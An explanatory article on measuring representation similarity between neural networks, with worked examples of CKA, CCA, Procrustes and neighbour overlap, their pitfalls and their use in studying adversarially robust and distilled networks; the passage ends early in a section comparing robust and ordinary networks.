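# Using representation similarity to assess robustness and knowledge distillation in neural networks

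## What does a representation similarity score measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. A representation similarity measure takes the activations of two networks on the same inputs, or of two layers in one network, and returns a single score for how similar those activations are. Some of these tools come from statistics, such as canonical correlation, which long predates deep networks. Neuroscientists use similar methods to compare brain areas and species. Machine learning researchers adopted these tools to find out whether networks that perform equally well also work alike internally.

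The question matters especially for robust networks and student networks. A robust network is trained to keep its predictions when someone tampers slightly with the input, and a student network is trained to imitate another network, its teacher. In both cases, the usual training objective constrains the network's output but not its intermediate representations.

### Why neurons do not line up

A layer's representation of a set of inputs, say a thousand photographs, is the matrix of its activations, with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a representation similarity measure as a function from two such matrices to one number. Both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order so that the rows correspond, but the columns need not correspond, and many measures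 allow the two layers to differ in width.

The order of the columns is arbitrary, so we can't simply compare the matrices column by column. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, doesn't change the function the network computes. Neuron 17 in one network therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 in another.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether neurons in one network could be matched one-to-one with neurons in another. They trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from different random starting points. The copies' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers then paired each neuron in one copy with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near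 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one. Li and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that two networks may represent the same features with different numbers of neurons. If one network represents human faces with six neurons and the other with five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner, even though each group as a whole represents the same thing. This is a reason to compare entire layers at once.

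### Robust networks and students

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. For images, researchers often limit either the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm).

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

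$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to make even that loss small.

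Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts somewhere inside the allowed region, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into the region if it has left, and repeats. To check whether PGD misses much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that attacks that follow gradients won't find much worse perturbations, though an isolated one could still exist.

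Making a network more robust lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for one architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The ordinary network classified 94.9% of unchanged test images correctly and 0% of adversarial ones. After adversarial training, the same architecture classified 87.6% of unchanged images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 44.2% of adversarial ones (its robust accuracy).

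Knowledge distillation is used when a large network, or a committee of networks, performs well but takes too much computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed training a small student network on the full output probabilities of the large model, called the teacher, instead of on the correct labels alone. They reasoned that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a teacher shown a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one.

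Those small probabilities hardly affect an ordinary loss, so Hinton and colleagues soften them first. A network computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, and the carrot has all but vanished. At T = 5 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the ranking of the wrong answers is plain to see. The student trains at the same raised temperature, on a loss of this form:

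$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(T)\,\Vert\,q(T)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q(1)\big)$$

The first term is the KL divergence, the usual measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, from the teacher's probabilities p to the student's q. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct label, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight λ on it. The factor T² compensates for gradients that shrink as the temperature rises. (They wrote the first term as a cross-entropy too. It differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so the student learns the same thing from either.)

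The method works well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 test errors, while a smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also matched the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once they had corrected its bias against the missing class. Evidently a student can learn a lot from the teacher's outputs. These results don't show whether it also learns the teacher's internal representations, because no term in the loss involves a hidden layer.

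Comparing representations can reveal differences between networks that loss and accuracy miss. For robust networks, Cianfarani and colleagues point out that loss and accuracy do not allow a comparison layer by layer. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy or makes a network overfit, these metrics cannot show whether the problem lies in the early layers or the late ones. Similar representations could also make interpretability research much easier, because if all robust networks for a task arrived at nearly the same representation, a finding about how one works would apply to the rest. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tests whether they do. For distilled students, the concern is that good overall scores may hide a lost ability. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the language model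 GPT-2 with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2 on a task that requires working out which of two named people is the indirect object of a sentence. Accuracy fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student, and the components that do this job in the teacher had no surviving counterpart in the student, so an explanation of the teacher's mechanism would not have applied to the student.

### Four scores and one small example

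As an example, suppose two networks receive the same four inputs: a large cat, a small cat, a large dog and a small dog. The first network has a layer with two neurons. One separates cats from dogs, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) over the four inputs, and the other separates large from small, with activations (1, −1, 1, −1). These activations form the columns of a 4 × 2 matrix X. The second network has only the cat-dog neuron, so its matrix Y is the single column (1, 1, −1, −1). Every column has mean zero, as the measures below normally require.

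**Linear CKA.** Centered kernel alignment is the most widely used of the scores. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. For centered X and Y its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means: square every entry, add them up, take the square root. The calculation for the example goes as follows.

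1. Multiply each neuron of the second network with each neuron of the first. The cat-dog neuron with itself gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and with the size neuron it gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. So YᵀX = (4, 0), and its squared norm is 16.
2. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is √(16 + 16) = 4√2, about 5.66.
3. YᵀY is the single number 4.
4. CKA = 16 / (4√2 × 4), about 0.71.

The same number has a second reading, and it is the more useful one. The numerator also equals what one gets by building, for each network, a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, then multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing. In the first network the large cat has a dot product of 2 with itself, 0 with the small cat, 0 with the large dog and −2 with the small dog. In the second network its dot products are 1 with either cat and −1 with either dog. Carrying this through all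 sixteen entries gives 16 again. CKA thus compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and for this purpose the identity of the neurons does not matter. A rotation or reflection of the activations leaves every dot product alone, and so does a reshuffling of neurons. Multiplying all activations by one positive constant cancels out of the fraction. (The word "kernel" is there because one can replace the dot product with other similarity functions. Kornblith and colleagues found that a common alternative gave similar results in most experiments.)

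**Mean CCA.** Canonical correlation analysis grants the two representations more freedom. It looks for a weighted combination of neurons in each network such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower layer runs out:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\,\mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \text{mean CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

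with p the width of the narrower layer. In the example, put a weight of 1 on the first network's cat-dog neuron and 0 on its size neuron. The combination reproduces the second network exactly, so $\rho_1$ = 1 and mean CCA is 1. The score is perfect, even though one of the networks has no information about size.

Mean CCA does not change under any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches some directions and squashes others. This invariance is defensible because a network's next layer could always undo such a transformation with its own weights, but Kornblith and colleagues argue that training is sensitive to the stretching. They also prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score with this invariance gives the same result for any two representations of full rank. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting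 points and tested whether each score matched a layer to the layer at the same depth in another copy. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, and mean CCA 1.4%. CCA did far better on Transformer networks, where all layers have equal width.

**Procrustes distance.** Here the idea is to rotate or reflect one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measure what separates them:

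$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here, each singular value measures the strength of one direction that the two representations share. Rotating or reflecting a representation doesn't change the distance. Shifting or rescaling it does, so researchers usually remove these effects first by centering the columns and dividing each matrix by its norm. If one layer is narrower, they add columns of zeros to its matrix to match the other's width.

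In the example, X has norm √8, about 2.83, and Y has norm 2. After scaling, XᵀY has entries 4/(2.83 × 2), about 0.71, and 0, so its only non-zero singular value is 0.71. The distance is √(1 + 1 − 1.41) = √0.586, about 0.77. A distance of zero would mean a perfect match, and the maximum is √2, about 1.41.

Published Procrustes figures follow different conventions. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared distance, which would be 0.586 here on a scale from 0 to 2. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich convert a distance d into a similarity with (2 − d)/2, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if d is the squared distance.

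CKA and Procrustes ignore the same transformations once the matrices have unit norm, but they weigh shared directions differently. CKA adds up the squares of the singular values, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026). Suppose two layers share one strong direction with singular value 10 and ten weak ones with singular value 1. The weak directions supply half of the Procrustes sum (10 of 20) but only about a tenth of the CKA sum (10 of 110). *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalized representations, Procrustes distance bounds the average distance between the outputs of linear decoders reading the two representations.

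**Nearest-neighbour overlap.** The remaining score is local. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in each representation, then divide the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity, and the score is its average over all n inputs:

$$\mathrm{Jaccard}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{|N_k^X(i)\cup N_k^Y(i)|}$$

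Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich use each input's ten nearest neighbours and measure closeness by the angle between centered activations. Rotating the activations or scaling them uniformly therefore doesn't change the score. Changing the distances between faraway inputs doesn't change it either, as long as each input keeps the same neighbours.

The four-input example is too symmetrical for this score, because in the first network the large cat is equally close to the small cat and the large dog. Doubling the activations of one neuron in that network, and leaving the second network unchanged, breaks the tie and shows how all four scores behave.

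| Score | Changes it ignores | Original example | Cat-dog neuron doubled | Size neuron doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Mean CCA | shift and any invertible linear transformation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | rotation and reflection; shift and uniform scaling after preprocessing | 0.77 | 0.46 | 1.05 |
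| Jaccard overlap, k = 1 | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; shift after centering | tie | 1 | 0 |

The first network contains exactly the same information in all three versions. Only the scale of one neuron's activations changes, yet CKA ranges from 0.24 to 0.97. Kornblith and colleagues explain that linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains. A high CKA therefore means that the two representations agree in their largest directions of variation. We cannot tell from the score whether these directions are the ones that matter for the task. Each of the other measures also has weaknesses.

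### Reading a heatmap

Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers usually compare all of them at once in a heatmap. The horizontal axis lists the layers of one network and the vertical axis lists the layers of another (or of the same one), both from input to output. The colour of each cell shows the CKA between its two layers, and in most published plots brighter cells mean higher similarity. An axis can list more layers than the network's stated depth, since many authors count every intermediate step as a layer.

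When both axes show the same network, the diagonal is 1 by definition, so only the cells off the diagonal are informative. If the map is bright near the diagonal and dark away from it, the representation keeps changing with depth. Bright areas far from the diagonal mean that distant layers arrange the inputs in much the same way. Kornblith and colleagues found an extreme case in a classifier whose layers they had repeated eight times, where more than half of the network closely resembled its last layer. They checked this interpretation by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. When the axes show two different networks, a bright diagonal means that layers at the same depth represent the inputs similarly.

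Two patterns, the checkerboard and the block structure, recur often. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) describes a checkerboard in residual networks, where shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. Layers just after a shortcut resemble one another more than they resemble the layers inside the blocks. The checkerboard is a product of the architecture and gives little information about what the network has learned. The block structure is a large bright square that covers many consecutive layers and appears when a network is large relative to its training data. Nguyen and colleagues traced it to a single dominant direction of variation that these layers preserve and pass along. When they removed that direction from the activations, the square nearly disappeared.

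Computing CKA for such plots on the whole dataset at once would require holding every activation in memory. Nguyen and colleagues instead compute the terms in CKA on batches of 256 inputs and average them across batches, using an estimator whose expected value does not depend on the batch size. Cianfarani and colleagues use the same approach.

### Activations and predictions

The measures so far assess representational similarity by comparing activations. Functional similarity compares outputs and is much easier to define, because the output for "cat" means the same thing in both networks. The simplest functional measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks choose the same class. Agreement between a student and its teacher on unseen inputs is called fidelity. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a finer measure that compares the full probability distributions by averaging the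 KL divergence of each from their mean. Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, also tests functional similarity.

According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, two networks that predict differently must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. However, networks that predict alike may still have quite different representations. For example, if the task is to tell the cats from the dogs, the first network can put zero weight on its size neuron. The two networks then agree on 100% of inputs, but their CKA is 0.71, or 0.24 if the size neuron's activations vary over a larger range. If the task is instead to judge size, the second network can only guess.

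Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, formalize this as a theorem. They count two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks, and as representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Under these definitions, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that depends on the input alone. Functional similarity on one task does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to CKA scores, because it requires exactly equal information and ideal classifiers that extract all of it. A CKA of 0.9 indicates similar geometry, but a real network's final layer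 may respond strongly to the small differences that remain.

It is hard to know when a similarity score is right. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, note that there is no general ground truth to check a score against, since networks can differ in accuracy, the features they rely on, training data and much else. Researchers use two substitutes. They can build groups of networks that ought to differ, for instance by training some on correct labels and others on random ones, and test whether a measure distinguishes the groups. This test is only as reliable as the assumption that the groups differ. They can also check whether networks with different predictions receive low similarity scores, but a mismatch between predictions and scores may come from the final classifier rather than the representation.

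## When does a similarity score mislead?

A small change to the four-input example produces a misleading score. The first network has a cat-dog neuron and a size neuron, the second has only the cat-dog neuron, and their CKA is 0.71. Tripling the activations of the first network's cat-dog neuron, to (3, 3, −3, −3), makes the numerator of CKA 12² = 144 and the denominator √(36² + 4²) × 4, about 144.9. The score rises to 0.99, even though the second network still cannot distinguish large animals from small ones.

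### Large directions hide small ones

Ding and colleagues tested for this problem in a version of the language model BERT with 768 neurons per layer. They split a layer's activations into principal components, which are directions of variation, and deleted them from smallest to largest. As they deleted more, they measured the distance between the full representation and what remained, and trained a linear classifier on the remainder to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted the deletions as detectable once the distance exceeded the usual distance between two BERTs trained from different random starting points.

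In BERT's last layer the classifier started at 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The measures differed widely in how much damage it took to reach the threshold. (Projection-weighted CCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.)

| Measure | Components deleted before the damage is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
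| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA crossed the threshold, only about 23 components were left and the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues say CKA fails to detect changes outside the ten largest components.

CCA did well on this test but badly on another. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of one BERT with each other and with the layers of a BERT trained from a different random seed. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. Random initialization therefore affected the distance more than even large differences in depth did. CKA did much better on this test, and Procrustes distance fell in between. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization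 adds noise mainly to unimportant directions in the representation, and that CCA gives those directions too much weight.

Similarity scores can miss differences in robustness. In one test, 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed varied considerably in how well they classified corrupted images, such as those with added noise or altered contrast. The distance between two networks' representations of clean images was almost unrelated to the difference in their accuracy on corrupted ones. Averaged over layers and 19 kinds of corruption, the rank correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. The correlations were higher, between 0.46 and 0.57, for a set of fine-tuned BERTs whose accuracy on unusual sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Perhaps the scores can detect large differences in robustness like these but not modest ones.

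### Predictions can stay the same while CKA changes

CKA can also be low when two networks are alike in every way that matters for the task. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the inputs move together. Take a representation, leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

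$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average activation of the inputs that were not moved, the denominator is the average squared length of all the original activations, and the λ's are the variances along the principal components. D is roughly the number of directions the representation uses.

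In the first network of the four-input example, we can move both dogs further away from the cats. Half of the inputs don't move, so the first factor is 1. The cats' average is (1, 0), which has squared length 1, and every input has squared length 2, so the ratio is ½. The inputs vary equally in two directions, so D = 2. The limit is ½ × √2, or about 0.71. The score therefore falls from 1 toward 0.71, even though cats and dogs become easier to tell apart and the sizes stay just as distinct.

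The drop can be far larger on a real dataset. Suppose all but one of 10,000 images move together. CKA ignores shifts of the whole set, so this is the same as moving the one image away from the rest. The first factor is now 1/9,999, and this single outlier can reduce CKA almost to zero. Davari and colleagues confirmed both effects in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved a whole class of images without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA with the original quickly fell towards 0, although one linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but the image had to move much further.

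They then retrained the classifier to keep its original outputs while making the CKA heatmap of its layers match a target they chose. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4%, both when they made the first and last layers look alike and when they made all the layers look different. They also made the heatmap resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.7%. When they inspected one of the altered networks, they found that it had moved a group of images from a single class far away from everything else, although the training objective did not specifically require this.

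These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never run into the problem. But something similar also happens by accident, since a few dominant images can produce the block structure seen in the heatmaps of large networks. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task differently, at least until someone has checked for outliers.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

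Two networks can also have a high similarity score without having learned anything in common. Images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in a network's early layers, whatever its weights are. CKA compares which inputs each layer represents similarly, so similarities already present in the pixels can raise the score.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layer of an image classifier trained on ImageNet with the first layer of the same network after further training on CIFAR-10. The CKA was 0.95. They then made two scrambled versions of the original network by adding large random noise to its weights, and the CKA between those was 0.99. Davari and colleagues compared a trained network with an untrained one and with one trained on random labels. They also found fairly high CKA in the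 early layers, even though the filters in those layers looked completely different.

Cui and colleagues' remedy is to subtract whatever the inputs can explain. Let K be the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, and K₀ the same table computed from the raw pixels. They replace K with

$$K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$

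where ⟨·,·⟩ means multiplying two tables entry by entry and summing. They do this for both networks, remove any negative eigenvalues and then compute CKA as usual. The scrambled pair now scores 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

The correction mostly helps in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet network and counted the pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all of the pairs did so with the corrected version of CKA, but with ordinary CKA either none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, almost none did with either version.

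Whether the inherited similarity should count as an error is debatable. If two networks both preserve the arrangement of the pixels, they are alike in that respect, but it would be a mistake to attribute that similarity to training. The 0.99 score may also be partly due to the small sample, since Cui and colleagues used only 20 images in that example.

### Too few inputs

When a layer has many neurons and the sample has few inputs, even unrelated representations get a high CKA. CKA takes two tables of dot products between inputs, one for each network, multiplies them entry by entry, and sums the results. For unrelated networks, the products off the diagonal vary in sign and roughly cancel. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonal always increases the sum. In a wide layer these entries are much larger than the others, and in a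 small sample they make up a larger share of the table. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to these diagonal entries in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices. If both have n rows and p columns, it simplifies to

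$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

For 512 neurons, the formula gives a bias of 0.05 with 10,000 inputs, 0.50 with 512 inputs, and 0.84 with 100 inputs. Convolutional layers are especially risky because they compute each feature at every position in the image. If every position counts separately, a layer with 64 features on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 columns, and the formula gives 0.87 even with 10,000 images. The actual bias should be lower because real activations are correlated with one another and behave like a smaller number of columns.

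Murphy and colleagues also show that researchers can easily mistake the bias for a finding. They compared image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for the other.

The remedy, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, is to leave out the self-pairings. Set the diagonals of both tables to zero, call the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and compute

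$$H(\tilde K,\tilde L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The first term compares the two tables without their diagonals, and the other two correct for centering. Debiased CKA is H for the two networks divided by the square root of H for each network with itself. It can be slightly negative, and for unrelated representations it stays close to 0. Murphy and colleagues found that it gave zero for the shuffled brain recordings. The batch method of Nguyen and colleagues uses the same estimator.

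Chun and colleagues show that even the debiased score is too low when researchers record only some of a layer's neurons. Sampling 100 neurons from each of two identical populations that each vary along 100 equally important directions gives an expected score of about 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters most for brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial network.

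Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator at all, so corrections can only shrink the bias. They study an alternative that subtracts where CKA divides:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=H(X,X)+H(Y,Y)-2H(X,Y)$$

This squared distance does have an unbiased estimator, with a further correction for sampled neurons. Its variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. However, the distance has no fixed maximum and changes with the scale of the activations, so it is harder to interpret than a score between 0 and 1.

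Searching for the best match also biases scores upward. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and deeper networks give more. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this and for the effect of width. They shuffle the inputs of one network many times, repeat the whole analysis each time (including the search for the best layer) and find the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. A score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

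The correction changed a well-known result. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network processes images and the other text. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the similarity of a pair rose with the capability of its language model, with a correlation of 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes. After the correction, these correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks share only about 1% of their neighbours by chance, however wide their layers are.

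### Does any measure work everywhere?

Every similarity measure has some weakness. The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues compares 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

In two of the tests, Klabunde and colleagues compare the scores with differences in accuracy or output among ten networks that differ only in their random seed. Three other tests use groups of networks that ought to differ because their training data varies in how many labels are random, how reliably an artificial clue gives away the answer, or how heavily the images or texts have been altered. The last test checks whether layers close together in a network score higher than layers far apart.

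No measure was best for all three types of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap (Jaccard) was best for images, and Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The results also depended on how a measure was calculated. When Klabunde and colleagues did not scale both representations to the same size, Procrustes became much better at spotting BERTs trained on random labels (0.86 instead of 0.49, where 1 is perfect separation), but worse at separating image classifiers by how heavily their training images had been altered (0.58 instead of 0.71).

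For one image classifier, ResNet-18, CKA separated the groups perfectly in the random-label and artificial-clue tests. But its correlation with differences in output was only 0.30, and no measure exceeded 0.45. For images, at least, it seems much easier to tell apart networks trained in very different ways than to predict how differently two similarly trained networks will behave. ReSi covers only the last hidden layer, so these rankings may not hold for earlier ones.

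Even with newer measures, which one works best still depends on the task. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes a version of CKA that compares each input only with its nearest neighbours. In its ReSi tests, this version did best on images, standard CKA did best on language, and several neighbour-based measures tied on graphs. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compares how well different scores separate families of models and similarly concludes that researchers should choose a measure for the distinction they want to draw rather than for its popularity.

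Part of the difficulty may come from the networks rather than the measures. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks without nonlinearities, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In these networks, many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. The similarity between networks that compute the same function fluctuated unpredictably for types of solution that leave the hidden representation free to vary, but was stable for types that allow only one representation. Even then, two networks with the same function but different types of solution did not match perfectly.

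*Contravariance Theory* considers networks with only as many neurons as their task requires. It proves that if a linear transformation can turn one such network's activations into another's at two neighbouring layers, their individual neurons must also match, apart from differences in scale. For these networks, the choice between a strict and a loose measure should matter little. But the success of distillation suggests that many networks have more neurons than they need. CKA is also sensitive to the differences in scale that the theorem allows. If we compare the first network in the four-input example with a copy whose cat-dog neuron is three times as strong, every neuron still matches apart from scale, but the CKA is 0.78.

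### How to compare two networks

Most of these problems have a practical remedy. A careful comparison goes roughly like this:

1. **Fix the inputs, the pooling and the layer pairing before looking at any scores.** Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, show how much the inputs matter. They measured how well speech models capture the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Trained models beat simple sound features by 0.0545 on average, but choosing a different set of vowels, with the number of vowels unchanged, moved this gap by 0.146. Pooling means deciding whether to average a feature over all positions in an image or treat each position as a separate column, which changes the width of the layer and therefore the bias. As for pairing, either compare layers at the same depth or correct for the search as Gröger and colleagues do.

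2. **Use a debiased estimator,** and as many inputs as is practical.

3. **Measure a floor.** Shuffled inputs show how high the score can get by chance, but shuffling also destroys any similarity inherited from the inputs. An untrained network keeps that similarity, so it makes a better floor for early layers. In Cui and colleagues' example, the trained pair's 0.95 looks impressive until one sees that the scrambled pair scored 0.99. To find out whether a student has picked up its teacher's representation, the floor should be a network with the student's architecture that was trained without the teacher. Otherwise the score may only show that both networks learned the same task.

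4. **Measure a ceiling,** by training the same model from two random seeds. Suppose two ordinary networks score 0.80 with each other, and an ordinary and a robust network score 0.75. Most of the distance from 1 is then due to the seed and not to adversarial training. With both ends in hand, one can report where a score falls between them, (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). Khaous and Wisniewski use a scale like this, running from untrained networks to a perfect match. On it, the advantage of the trained speech models is about 11% of the range, and the effect of changing the vowels is about 29%.

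5. **Use several measures with different weaknesses.** CKA, Procrustes and nearest-neighbour overlap are a reasonable set. If CKA is high and Procrustes similarity is low, the networks may agree in their largest directions and differ in the smaller ones. If CKA is low and neighbour overlap is high, a few outliers may be responsible.

6. **Check the result against behaviour.** For a robust network this means clean and robust accuracy, and for a student it means fidelity to the teacher. A simple classifier trained on each layer can also show whether a particular feature is missing. Almudévar and Ortega tested their theorem with a similarity measure of their own: nearly identical representations almost always supported nearly the same accuracy, but equally good accuracy was also common when similarity was low.

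## How do robust and non-robust networks differ inside?

Adversarial training changes a network's representations at nearly every depth. Cianfarani and colleagues compared ordinary and robust networks layer by layer on three image datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used Wide ResNets, residual networks that come in different widths. The main one, WRN-28-10, has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version. For ImageNette and ImageWoof, an easy and a hard subset of ImageNet with ten classes each, they used the 50-layer ResNet-50.

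The robust networks trained on ten-step PGD attacks with a budget ε of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets. These budgets limit the change in any pixel value to about 3% and 1.6% of its range, respectively. The test attacks took 20 steps. The heatmaps count every intermediate step in a network's computation as a layer, so they show about 80 layers for the Wide ResNet and more than 120 for ResNet-50.

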